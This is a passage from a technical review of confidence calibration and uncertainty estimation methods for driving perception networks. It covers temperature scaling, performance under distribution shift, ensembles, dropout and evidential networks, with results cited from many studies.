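Isotonic regression uses a step function instead of a single number. It maps each old confidence to the share of correct predictions near it in the held-out set, while ensuring that the new confidence never falls as the old one rises. If predictions at 0.90 are right 70% of the time and an equal number at 0.95 are right 66% of the time, it assigns 0.68 to both. Histogram binning is similar but uses fixed bins and lets the new confidence fall as the old one rises. Spline calibration fits a smooth curve.

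Other methods can adjust each class differently. Matrix scaling multiplies the list of logits by a learned matrix and adds a learned constant to each result. It can correct a network that is overconfident about cars and underconfident about cyclists, but it can also change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear adjustment of this kind that never changes the predicted class.

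Guo and colleagues compared these methods, except splines, on networks with very different calibration errors. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) on test images.

| Network and images | Uncorrected | Temperature | Histogram | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 16.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.0% | 25.5% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-100 | 4.9% | 2.0% | 6.5% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
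| 110-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 4.6% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| 161-layer DenseNet, ImageNet | 6.3% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.2% | no result |
| 152-layer ResNet, ImageNet | 5.5% | 1.9% | 4.4% | 4.8% | no result |

Matrix scaling failed because it has too many parameters. For the 100 classes of CIFAR-100, it had to learn 10,100 parameters from a held-out set of only 5,000 images. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, it did not converge. Guo and colleagues also tried learning a separate factor for each class, and the factors came out almost equal. The networks were therefore overconfident by nearly the same amount in every class, which is why one number could correct them.

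### One temperature encodes one error rate

Those results apply when the training, held-out and test images all come from the same distribution. Suppose engineers fit the temperature of 2.73 on clear-weather scenes, where the network is right 90% of the time. In fog, its accuracy drops to 70% and its logit gap drops from 6 to 4. The scaled confidence falls only from 0.90 to 0.81, which is 11 points too high. The right temperature for this fog would be 4.7, but the engineers can't work that out from the clear-weather images.

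Adding some fog to the held-out set helps only a little. If one image in ten shows fog, the best single temperature rises from 2.73 to only 2.84, and the confidence in fog is still 0.80. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that weather lasts for minutes and may be rare in the calibration data, so the conditions a car meets are not a random sample of that data. A car in a fog bank may process thousands of foggy images in a row, and its confidence can be too high throughout, even if it is well calibrated on average over all weather.

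Measurements on real images are consistent with this arithmetic. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested classifiers of satellite images under increasing amounts of artificial cloud, using temperatures fitted on clean images. For one pretrained network at the third level of cloud, the ECE was 0.400 without scaling and 0.403 with it. At the fourth level, scaling made the ECE worse but still improved the negative log-likelihood. The two scores can move in opposite directions because ECE doesn't measure how the remaining probability is divided among the other classes.

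More flexible corrections have the same weakness. In *Explainable Diabetic Retinopathy Classification Using Vision Foundation Models* (2026), isotonic regression lowered the ECE of one eye-disease classifier from 0.114 to 0.072 on an internal dataset. On an external dataset, the ECE fell only from 0.174 to 0.142, so the corrected confidence was still less reliable there than the uncorrected confidence was on the internal data.

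A correction that works on average across a dataset can still be wrong for individual scenes. *A Calibration Audit of Confidence in Feed-Forward 3D Reconstruction Models* (2026) examined seven networks that reconstruct a scene's geometry from images and attach a confidence to each pixel. A formula with two constants, fitted separately for each network and dataset, removed most of the overconfidence. The formula did not work for single scenes because the spread of errors varied between scenes. The audit found no way to predict that spread without labels from the scene itself, and a vehicle has no labels for the scene it is driving through.

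### Labels that hide disagreement

The held-out set also determines what counts as correct. Suppose ten people label a blurred shape at the roadside, and seven choose "pedestrian" and three choose "cyclist". Most datasets store only the majority label, "pedestrian". The negative log-likelihood then falls with every increase in the network's confidence in "pedestrian", up to 1, although a randomly chosen labeller would agree only 70% of the time.

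*Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Tao, Luo and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the effect on artificial data with three clusters of points, one of which has labels split 70 to 30. Temperature scaling on majority labels gave $T = 0.62$, which raised the network's confidence. The ECE fell from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against majority labels, but rose from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn from the actual split. A developer who stored only majority labels would see only the improvement.

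The bias also appears with real photographs. For a ResNet on CIFAR-10 images that many people had labelled, fitting the temperature to the majority labels gave 2.03, and fitting it to all the votes gave 3.18. With two classes and a logit gap of 6, those temperatures would give confidences of 0.95 and 0.87.

The remedy is to weight the loss by the share $\pi_k$ of labellers who chose each class, so that each image contributes $-\sum_k \pi_k \log q_k$. Using one randomly chosen vote per image worked as well as using all the votes, so developers need not pay for ten labels per image if they use one person's label instead of the majority's. The most flexible version that Tao and colleagues tested reduced the ECE against human votes by 55% to 87% compared with ordinary temperature scaling. Another version, which uses only majority labels and estimates the ambiguity from the network's confidence,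 reduced it by 9% to 77%.

Human votes are not always the right target in driving, because lidar or a later, closer image may show whether the blurred shape was a pedestrian or a cyclist. Engineers can then calibrate against the true answer, and the votes only indicate how hard the image was for people.

### Are newer networks still overconfident?

The networks in Guo and colleagues' study date from 2017 or earlier. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families and found no general trend toward worse calibration in newer or more accurate networks. Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixers, neither of which uses convolutions, were among the best calibrated. Both were well calibrated before any correction, and their calibration worsened more slowly than that of other families as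 image corruption increased.

Minderer and colleagues suspect that architecture is a major reason. Many of these networks were pretrained, meaning they first trained on a large general collection of images, but the amount of pretraining did not explain the differences. When they increased one convolutional network's pretraining set from 1.3 million to 300 million images, its ECE after temperature scaling stayed at about 1.8%. Larger networks were slightly worse calibrated on familiar images but tended to be better calibrated on corrupted ones.

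They also compared a more accurate network with a better calibrated one in a setting much like a confidence gate, where refusing to answer carries a fixed penalty and a wrong answer carries a larger one. The first network's error rate was 8 percentage points lower, and the second's ECE was 0.9 points lower. The more accurate network had the lower total penalty at every refusal rate up to 70%. The consequences on a real road are more complicated, but a developer who chose a network by its ECE alone could easily choose the worse one.

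Pretraining seems to help calibration when the data shift. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 networks on eight tasks, including wildlife photographs and several kinds of medical image, and tested them on data from other places, devices or populations. Networks that started from large pretrained models were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and a separate test showed that network size was not the reason. This is compatible with the result of Minderer and colleagues, because they varied the amount of pretraining and measured its effect on familiar photographs.

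Overconfidence has not disappeared, however. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a language model during training or fine-tuning. In all three, the ECE fell to its lowest point early, then rose while accuracy barely improved, much as Guo and colleagues saw nine years earlier. The ResNet ended with an ECE of 9.2% on CIFAR-100. The seven 3D reconstruction networks in the audit were also overconfident wherever the true geometry was available, and most overconfident where their confidence was highest.

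### Recalibration can remove a useful margin

Some newer networks are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer pretrained networks (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three more established ones (Swin, a Vision Transformer and ResNet) on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it. Of these versions, 95 came from applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, snow and motion blur, at five levels of severity. The other two were collections of new photographs, ImageNet-V2 and the much harder ImageNet-A.

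On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the newer networks were underconfident. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the images but had an ECE of 0.094, while the Vision Transformer was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer. Isotonic regression and splines did even better, probably because the held-out set was large enough to fit them well.

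Shifted images raised confidence relative to accuracy in every network. This increased the calibration error of the older networks, but in the newer ones it offset some of their existing underconfidence. On ImageNet-V2, the ECE of the newer networks fell by 0.022 to 0.037 even though they made more mistakes, while that of the older ones rose by 0.016 to 0.051. A lower ECE under shift therefore does not mean that the networks detected the shift.

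If a network is underconfident on familiar images, recalibrating it on those images removes a margin that can limit its overconfidence in unfamiliar conditions. For example, a two-class network might be right 90% of the time on familiar images but have a confidence of only 0.80, which corresponds to a logit gap of 1.39. Fitting a temperature on these images gives $T = 0.63$ and raises the confidence to 0.90. If fog then reduces the accuracy to 70% and the unscaled logit gap to 1, the network's confidence is 0.83 with the fitted temperature, compared with 0.73 without it.

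| | Accuracy | Confidence without scaling | Confidence with $T = 0.63$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar images | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.83 |

Without scaling, the network is overconfident in fog by 3 points. With scaling, it is overconfident by 13.

Hekler and colleagues measured this effect in EVA. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at the fourth level of corruption and by 0.034 at the fifth, and the other correction methods also left it more poorly calibrated than no correction. For ConvNeXt, scaling still improved calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. ResNet and the Vision Transformer generally still benefited somewhat on both sets of new photographs. The more elaborate methods lost their advantage over temperature scaling as the shift grew, and at the fifth level of corruption temperature scaling beat isotonic regression and splines for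 the Vision Transformer.

The pattern did not carry over to medical images. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned four of the architectures on breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans. The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, one old and one new, had the lowest calibration errors. When the researchers corrupted the skin photographs, the ECE rose with the error rate in all four networks. Hekler and colleagues conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from how the newer networks were trained, particularly from pretraining on huge numbers of similar photographs, and not from their architecture. Developers of driving systems also adapt general networks to specialised images, so they cannot assume that a network that is cautious on ImageNet will be cautious on the road. They need to test this on their own data, in the conditions that worry them.

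Engineers can also restore a margin deliberately. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures such as fabric and stone to the held-out set, about one for every ten ordinary images. Although the textures were unrelated to any of the eight tasks, adding them improved the calibration of single networks under shift on all eight. Plain temperature scaling with these extra images worked at least as well as a more complex method designed for shifted data. This is probably because no class is right for a texture, so the extra images push the temperature up. Calibration on familiar data often got worse, as one would expect from a fixed margin, and a driver would notice this as needless braking on clear days.

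### Adjusting the temperature while the car drives

A better solution would raise the temperature only when conditions are unusual. This requires a signal that can be computed without labels and rises when the network is more likely to be wrong. Density-aware calibration uses the distance between an image's features and those of known images as this signal. Roschewitz and colleagues found that it helped considerably on one set of mammograms, did harm in some combinations on tissue slides and had little effect on many of the other datasets.

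*Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) sets the temperature according to where a prediction's confidence ranks among others. This makes it less sensitive to a shift that scales all the logits together, but a uniform drop in the network's accuracy cannot be detected from ranks alone. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) instead tunes the temperature of a large general model on unlabelled test images until its predictions resemble those of a second, base model. However, the base model itself tends to become overconfident under shift, which makes its predictions a worse target.

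The most relevant test for driving used a DonkeyCar, a small model car with a camera, on an indoor track about 20 metres long. In *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*, Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict from one camera image whether the car would still be close enough to the centre of its path up to 50 time steps later. An overhead camera supplied the correct answers for training and testing. The researchers then froze the network and adjusted only its confidence, in three steps.

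First, they averaged the network's predictions over the original image and eight copies with slightly different contrast, colour and noise. Second, they computed two anomaly scores between 0 and 1. The perception score $\rho$ comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. Because the autoencoder trained only on normal driving, it reconstructs unusual images badly, and $\rho$ rises with the reconstruction error. The dynamics score $\delta$ measures how far the steering commands and the predictions of a learned model of the car's motion depart from normal. Third, they set the temperature for each moment:

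$$T_{\text{eff}} = T_k \, e^{\,w_\rho \rho + w_\delta \delta}$$

Here $T_k$ is an ordinary temperature for predictions $k$ steps ahead, fitted on normal driving. When both scores are zero, the method reduces to ordinary temperature scaling. If $T_k$ is 1.5, $w_\rho$ is 1 and $\delta$ is zero, a raw confidence of 0.95 becomes 0.88 in normal conditions and 0.67 when $\rho$ reaches 1.

Mao and colleagues fitted the weights $w_\rho$ and $w_\delta$ using normal driving and artificial corruptions such as fog, frost and pixelation. They tested on four real disturbances not used in the fitting: darkness, blur, random errors in the steering and throttle commands, and processing delays. The test set had 22,253 images. The table gives the ECE, averaged over predictions from 5 to 50 steps ahead.

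| Correction | Darkness | Blur | Command errors | Delays | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.365 | 0.221 | 0.251 | 0.259 | 0.274 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.305 | 0.166 | 0.194 | 0.206 | 0.218 |
| Isotonic regression | 0.332 | 0.189 | 0.202 | 0.208 | 0.233 |
| Density-aware | 0.266 | 0.136 | 0.152 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| Anomaly-informed | 0.165 | 0.098 | 0.076 | 0.127 | 0.116 |

The anomaly-informed temperature had the lowest error for every disturbance. Most of the gain over ordinary scaling came from averaging over altered images, which alone brought the mean error to 0.162, and from the perception score, which lowered it to 0.116. The dynamics score brought no further improvement. Mao and colleagues also found that, for their car, scores computed from camera images mostly did not miss steering faults, contrary to a common assumption. Although these faults begin outside the image,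 they soon push the car off its normal path, where the view is unusual.

The errors that remain after recalibration are large, averaging 16.5 percentage points in darkness and 12.1 in normal driving. Recalibration also cannot restore information that the network has lost. Before any correction, the AUROC for telling safe moments from unsafe ones fell from 0.94 in normal driving to 0.68 in darkness, and to 0.55 for predictions 50 steps ahead, which is close to guessing. Changing the temperature never moves a probability across 0.5, so every wrong "safe" prediction remains "safe" after the correction, though with less confidence.

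The perception score is also capped at 1, which it reaches when the reconstruction error is two standard deviations above its normal mean, so inputs with larger errors all get the same temperature. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may not extend to disturbances more severe than those used to fit it, and that reconstruction error can miss an ordinary-looking object in the wrong place. For example, it could miss a sofa in the lane on a clear day.

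Speed is a smaller problem. Computing everything from scratch takes about half a second per image, but the safety prediction takes only about 15 milliseconds, and the system can compute the anomaly scores separately and update them about once a second. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in that second, so if it suddenly entered fog, the system would briefly keep using the scaling temperature it chose before the fog. Mao and colleagues have not yet used the corrected confidence to control the car, so their results do not show whether doing so would keep the car on the track.

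## Ensembles, Bayesian approximations and distance-aware networks

Recalibration adjusts the confidence of one trained network. Many other networks would have fitted the same training data equally well, and some of them might give different predictions for a foggy image. Ensembles and Bayesian approximations average the probabilities of several such networks and treat their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. Running several networks may take too long in a vehicle, so researchers have also designed single networks that estimate how far an input is from the training data.

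### Turning disagreement into a number

Bayesian statistics gives every possible set of weights $w$ a probability, $p(w \mid D)$, that depends on how well those weights fit the training data $D$ and on prior assumptions. This distribution is the posterior, and the prediction for an input $x$ averages over it:

$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw$$

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a large network. Sampling methods replace it with the plain average $\bar{p}$ of the outputs $p_1,\dots,p_M$ of $M$ networks, called members. As before, epistemic uncertainty is the total entropy minus the average entropy of the members:

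$$\text{epistemic} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats. The table gives worked examples for three pairs of members that classify a lane as "clear" or "blocked".

| Member A | Member B | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
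| (0.95, 0.05) | (0.95, 0.05) | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| (0.70, 0.30) | (0.30, 0.70) | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.08 |

In the top row, both members are confident but disagree, so most of the uncertainty is epistemic. In the middle row they agree, so the epistemic uncertainty is zero, even if the lane is blocked and both are wrong. Members trained on the same images can make the same mistake, because none of them was trained on the situations those images leave out.

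The bottom row shows a weakness in the formula. The members choose different classes, but the formula attributes nearly all the uncertainty to noise because neither is confident. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) describes alternatives that compare the members pair by pair. The most sensitive alternative has no upper limit, so one member's near-zero probability for a class can dominate the result.

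For a quantity such as distance, the aleatoric part is the average of the members' variances and the epistemic part is the variance of their means. If two networks place a car at 20 and 30 metres, each with a standard deviation of 2 metres, the aleatoric variance is 4 and the epistemic variance is 25. The combined standard deviation is 5.4 metres.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units at each step, which reduces overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout also switches units off at random during prediction. The software runs the same image through the network many times, with different units switched off each time, and treats the outputs as predictions from the members of an ensemble. Developers train and store only one network, and a network that already uses dropout needs no retraining. However, changing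 the dropout rate to reduce overfitting also changes the size of the estimated uncertainty.

A deep ensemble consists of several networks, commonly five, with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Each network trains separately, usually with the data in a different order. At prediction time, the software runs all of them and averages their probabilities.

Gillis and Trappenberg attribute the better results of ensembles to the different weights their networks reach in training. A large network can fit the data well with weights from many separate regions, while the weights between those regions fit poorly. Networks with different starting weights usually end up in different regions and may generalise differently. The thinned networks of Monte Carlo dropout all stay close to one solution, so dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, especially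 far from the training data.

Stochastic variational inference learns a mean and a variance for every weight, which doubles the number of parameters, and then samples weights at prediction time. Its usual versions are similarly limited because they concentrate around one solution.

### Estimating uncertainty in one pass

The Laplace approximation starts from a trained network and needs no retraining. It measures how sharply the training loss rises when the weights move away from their final values. If the loss barely changes in some direction, the data did not determine the weights well, so the method gives them a large variance in that direction. Developers usually apply it only to the last layer, which takes little computation.

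With two classes, suppose the difference between the logits has mean $\mu$ and variance $v$. A standard approximation for the averaged probability is

$$p \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\mu/\sqrt{1+\pi v/8}}}$$

A logit difference of 4 gives a confidence of 0.98 with no variance and 0.86 with a variance of 10. Variance that grows with distance also limits how confident ReLU networks become. In the earlier example, the logit difference was $0.5\alpha - 1$ at distance $\alpha$, and the confidence reached 0.9999 at $\alpha = 20$. If the standard deviation of that difference grows with distance, say as $0.25\alpha$, the confidence is 0.94 at $\alpha = 20$ and never exceeds 0.96.

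The last-layer version treats the features as certain, so it cannot correct feature collapse. *Conformal Fusion Under Missing Modalities* (2026) describes the method as having negligible overhead and calibration close to that of deep ensembles. Gillis and Trappenberg, however, rate its calibration below that of ensembles and its detection of unfamiliar inputs near or below that of plain softmax confidence.

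Distance-aware networks tackle feature collapse directly. They constrain the feature extractor $f$ so that distances between features roughly follow distances between inputs:

$$c_1 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x_1) - f(x_2) \rVert \;\le\; c_2 \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

The lower bound prevents different inputs from collapsing onto the same features, and the upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large jumps. Three well-known methods enforce this and measure the distance in different ways:

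- **DUQ** (deterministic uncertainty quantification) keeps one central point per class in feature space. The score for a class falls with the distance to its point, and all the scores can be low at once because they need not add up to 1. An extra training penalty makes the features respond to changes in the input.
- **SNGP** (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance lowers the confidence much as in the Laplace formula.
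- **DDU** (deep deterministic uncertainty) fits a Gaussian distribution to each class's features after training. A low density signals epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the softmax output measures aleatoric uncertainty.

SNGP and DDU use spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch the difference between two inputs. In a network with shortcut connections, where each block adds a learned change $g(x)$ to its input $x$, this can also limit how much a block shrinks that difference. If $g$ stretches differences by a factor of at most 0.9, the difference between the block's outputs is between 0.1 and 1.9 times the difference between its inputs. These bounds multiply across blocks, so ten such blocks are guaranteed to preserve only a ten-billionth of the original difference. The constraint therefore discourages collapse but does not rule it out in practice.

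Evidential networks skip both distances and sampling. For each of $K$ classes, the network outputs an amount of "evidence" $e_k \ge 0$, which sets the parameters $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ of a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible class probabilities. With $S$ as the sum of the parameters, the predicted probability and the epistemic uncertainty are

$$p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

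With two classes and no evidence, both probabilities are 0.5 and $u$ is 1. With evidence of 9 for each class, the probabilities are still 0.5 but $u$ is 0.1. In principle, the network can therefore distinguish an ambiguous image from an unknown one.

### Computing cost per frame

A camera that takes 20 images a second leaves 50 milliseconds to process each one. If one pass through a perception network takes 15 milliseconds and passes run one after another, the methods compare roughly as follows, with training and storage given as multiples of those for one ordinary network.

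| Method | Training | Storage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 1 | 1 | 15 ms |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 passes | 1 | 1 | 300 ms |
| Deep ensemble, 5 members | 5 | 5 | 75 ms |
| Last-layer Laplace | 1, plus a short fit | slightly over 1 | about 15 ms |
| SNGP, DUQ, DDU | slightly over 1 | slightly over 1 | about 15 ms |
| Evidential network | 1 | 1 | 15 ms |

Twenty dropout passes is a typical setting, and *Evidential Transformation Network* (2026) uses it in all its comparisons. Ensemble members and dropout passes can each run in parallel, which shortens the wait. Five processors would bring the ensemble back to 15 milliseconds, but the vehicle would need the extra chips, memory and power. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that when developers start from large pretrained networks, training or running several copies can take too much computation to be practical.

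*The Road to Safety* describes full ensembles as impractical for real-time driving and presents a substitute that needs less computation. A HydraNet has one shared body and several output heads, which serve as the ensemble members. In Hydra distillation, developers first train a full ensemble and then train each head to match one member's predictions. This preserves the disagreement among members better than training a small network on the ensemble's average prediction.

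Sharing weights can also remove the diversity that makes an ensemble useful. BatchEnsemble stores one set of weights and gives each member only a few extra numbers that rescale them. Gillis and Trappenberg report that its members compute nearly the same function and detect unfamiliar inputs poorly. *Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) reports better results for regression on tabular data. Under distribution shift on a dataset from California, BatchEnsemble's negative log-likelihood was close to that of a full ensemble, although a single network had the best calibration.

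### The 2019 test under distribution shift

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of these methods under distribution shift. For photographs, they trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet. They then tested the networks on 80 altered versions of each test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption, such as blur and fog, at five levels of severity. They also tested the methods on rotated and shifted handwritten digits, newsgroup posts, 37 million online adverts and DNA sequences from bacteria.

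They compared an ordinary network against temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks and stochastic variational inference. They also applied dropout and variational inference to the last layer alone. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 altered test sets. The upper quartile is the ECE that a quarter of the sets exceeded.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
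|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 | 0.187 | not run | not run |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.071 | 0.123 |
| Last-layer variational | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.106 | 0.148 |

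Temperature scaling helped considerably when the shift was small, but its ECE rose steeply with severity. The ensemble kept its advantage as the shift grew more severe and was also the most accurate method under shift. Even so, its ECE on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.031 at the lower quartile to 0.110 at the upper quartile. As the shift increased, every method became less accurate and its uncertainty estimates less reliable.

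The ranking also varied between tasks. On handwritten digits, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary images but performed best under strong shifts. Ovadia and colleagues had difficulty getting it to work on ImageNet. On the advert data, where they simulated shift by randomly replacing categories, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. Dropout had the lowest median ECE, at 0.085. The ensemble was no better than the single network on this measure, although it had the best Brier score over most of the range of shifts.

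Even the best method, the ensemble, was far from reliable on the DNA test. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on 10 classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture of those and 60 unfamiliar classes. Fewer than 65% of the ensemble's predictions with confidence of at least 0.9 were right, so a system that accepted predictions at that threshold would have accepted wrong ones more than a third of the time.

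Most of the gain on photographs came from the first five members. *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift* (2026) found that classification performance on sleep recordings improved little beyond about ten members. It drew 100 random ensembles of each size from 20 trained networks.

### Single-pass networks as daylight fades

Single-pass methods would fit a vehicle's time budget much better, but their uncertainty must rise when the network starts making mistakes. In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether it does, separately from whether the methods detect novel inputs. They included SNGP, DUQ, DDU and MIR. In MIR, an extra part of the network must reconstruct the input from the network's features, which makes the network keep information that classification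 alone does not need.

The driving test used networks trained to label every pixel of images from CARLA, a driving simulator. The training images came from four simulated towns with the sun directly overhead. In the test images, the sun sank step by step to 5 degrees below the horizon. The test excluded ensembles because of the memory they required.

Postels and colleagues call their measure calibration, but it assesses how well uncertainty ranks images by the accuracy of their labels. The score is 1 if images with lower uncertainty always have more accurate labels, and 0 if the order is random. The table gives this score for the driving test and the AUROC for two tests of novelty detection, in which networks trained on pictures of clothing had to detect handwritten digits and networks trained on CIFAR-10 had to detect house numbers.

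| Method | Clothing vs digits (AUROC) | CIFAR-10 vs house numbers (AUROC) | Changing daylight (ranking score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.73 | 0.83 | 0.26 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.87 | 0.80 | not tested |
| DUQ | 0.95 | 0.77 | not tested |
| DDU | 0.91 | 0.69 | not tested |
| SNGP | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| MIR | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

SNGP and MIR detected novelty about as well as the slower methods, and SNGP also ranked its errors about as well under artificial noise. In changing daylight, both methods improved greatly on softmax but remained well behind dropout. When the sun was lowest, all the networks tended to label the whole sky as a building, and the softmax network was the most confident in this mistake. Changing the weather instead of the time of day led to the same conclusion.

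The novelty results also depend heavily on the implementation. Van Amersfoort and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.959 for detecting house numbers with DUE, a distance-preserving Gaussian process model. In tests by Postels and colleagues, DUE reached 0.843, and their version was also much less accurate on CIFAR-10. Tightening the distance constraint did not reliably improve novelty detection. Postels and colleagues suspect this is because pixel-by-pixel distance is a poor measure of how different two images are.

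### Would a larger network do as well?

An ensemble of five networks has five times as many weights as a single network, so its advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues checked this by doubling the number of filters in their CIFAR-10 network. Under medium and strong shifts, the wider network was neither more accurate nor better calibrated, which suggested that size did not explain the ensemble's advantage.

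In *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well. An ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks and one much wider network both had Brier scores of about 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and about 0.210 on a newly collected set of similar photographs. Using an ensemble and widening a single network also tended to improve predictions for the same images, with a correlation of 0.81 on familiar images and 0.76 on the new ones.

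Abe and colleagues then tested whether disagreement indicates novelty separately from the members' own uncertainty. Members disagree more on shifted images, but each member is also less certain there. The researchers therefore compared familiar and shifted images for which the members had the same average uncertainty. A separate signal of novelty should still have been higher on the shifted images, but disagreement was nearly identical, with differences of at most a few percentage points. The researchers advise caution about using ensembles to separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

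Finally, they compared ensembles with 137 single networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet. An ensemble performed under shift as one would expect of a single network that did equally well on familiar data. This may also explain the result of Ovadia and colleagues, because widening a network does not always improve its performance. All the shifted images in the main experiments still showed known classes, so the findings are weaker evidence about how ensembles handle a strange object on the road.

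*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) gives this view some theoretical support. It studies simplified networks in which only the last layer learns, and proves that an ensemble of very large networks of this kind is nearly equivalent to one network with the same total number of parameters. Disagreement between the ensemble's members measures how much they differ from a still larger network, and this difference generally does not match any standard definition of uncertainty.

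Abe and colleagues nevertheless regard ensembles as a dependable way to improve a network, since training one large network to match them is not always easy. Newer results are mixed. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) found that deep ensembles for El Niño forecasts became more useful as the simulated climate moved further from the training data, while the uncertainty of single networks often failed to reflect the change. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026) found almost no benefit on graphs, which are data structured as connected points. Ensembles raised the probability of the correct class by less than 1% on this data, compared with about 20% in standard image tests, and did no better under shift.

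For a vehicle, the choice between an ensemble and a single wider network depends partly on hardware. A wider network also takes longer to run, so it does not avoid the extra computation of an ensemble. But a developer whose hardware can run five networks should also test one larger network that uses the same amount of computation before assuming that disagreement among the five adds safety.

### Does evidential uncertainty measure ignorance?

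Training with a proper score rewards a network for predicting the true class probabilities. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) showed in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* that the losses proposed for evidential networks do not reward accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty in the same way. The training labels give the correct class but provide no target for epistemic uncertainty.

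Suppose 95% of similar images show a clear lane. Dirichlet distributions with parameters (19, 1) and (190, 10) both predict "clear" with probability 0.95, but their epistemic uncertainties are 0.10 and 0.01. A loss that scores only the average prediction is the same for both. Another type of loss is averaged over the whole Dirichlet distribution. Its expected value is 0.227 for (19, 1) and 0.201 for (190, 10), and it approaches 0.199 as the parameters grow without limit. Minimizing this loss therefore pushes the network to report unlimited evidence, however few images it was trained on.

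Developers counter this with a regularizer, an extra term that penalises high evidence, but the weight they choose for it then helps determine how much uncertainty the network outputs. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reviews proofs that the first type of loss has no unique optimum and that, without a regularizer, the optimum of the second collapses to complete certainty. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, conclude that the resulting uncertainty is relative, not absolute. A value of 0.10 may help rank one image above another, but it does not measure the network's actual epistemic uncertainty.

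Other versions give the network more information. Prior networks train on examples of unfamiliar inputs, and posterior networks estimate how densely the training data fill the feature space. Both can reduce overconfidence far from the training data, although prior networks depend on how well their examples represent the unfamiliar inputs they later receive. The difficulty with the loss seems fundamental, since *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) finds that this kind of uncertainty seems to have no strictly proper loss, and that learning it requires a prior assumption.

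### Can methods separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

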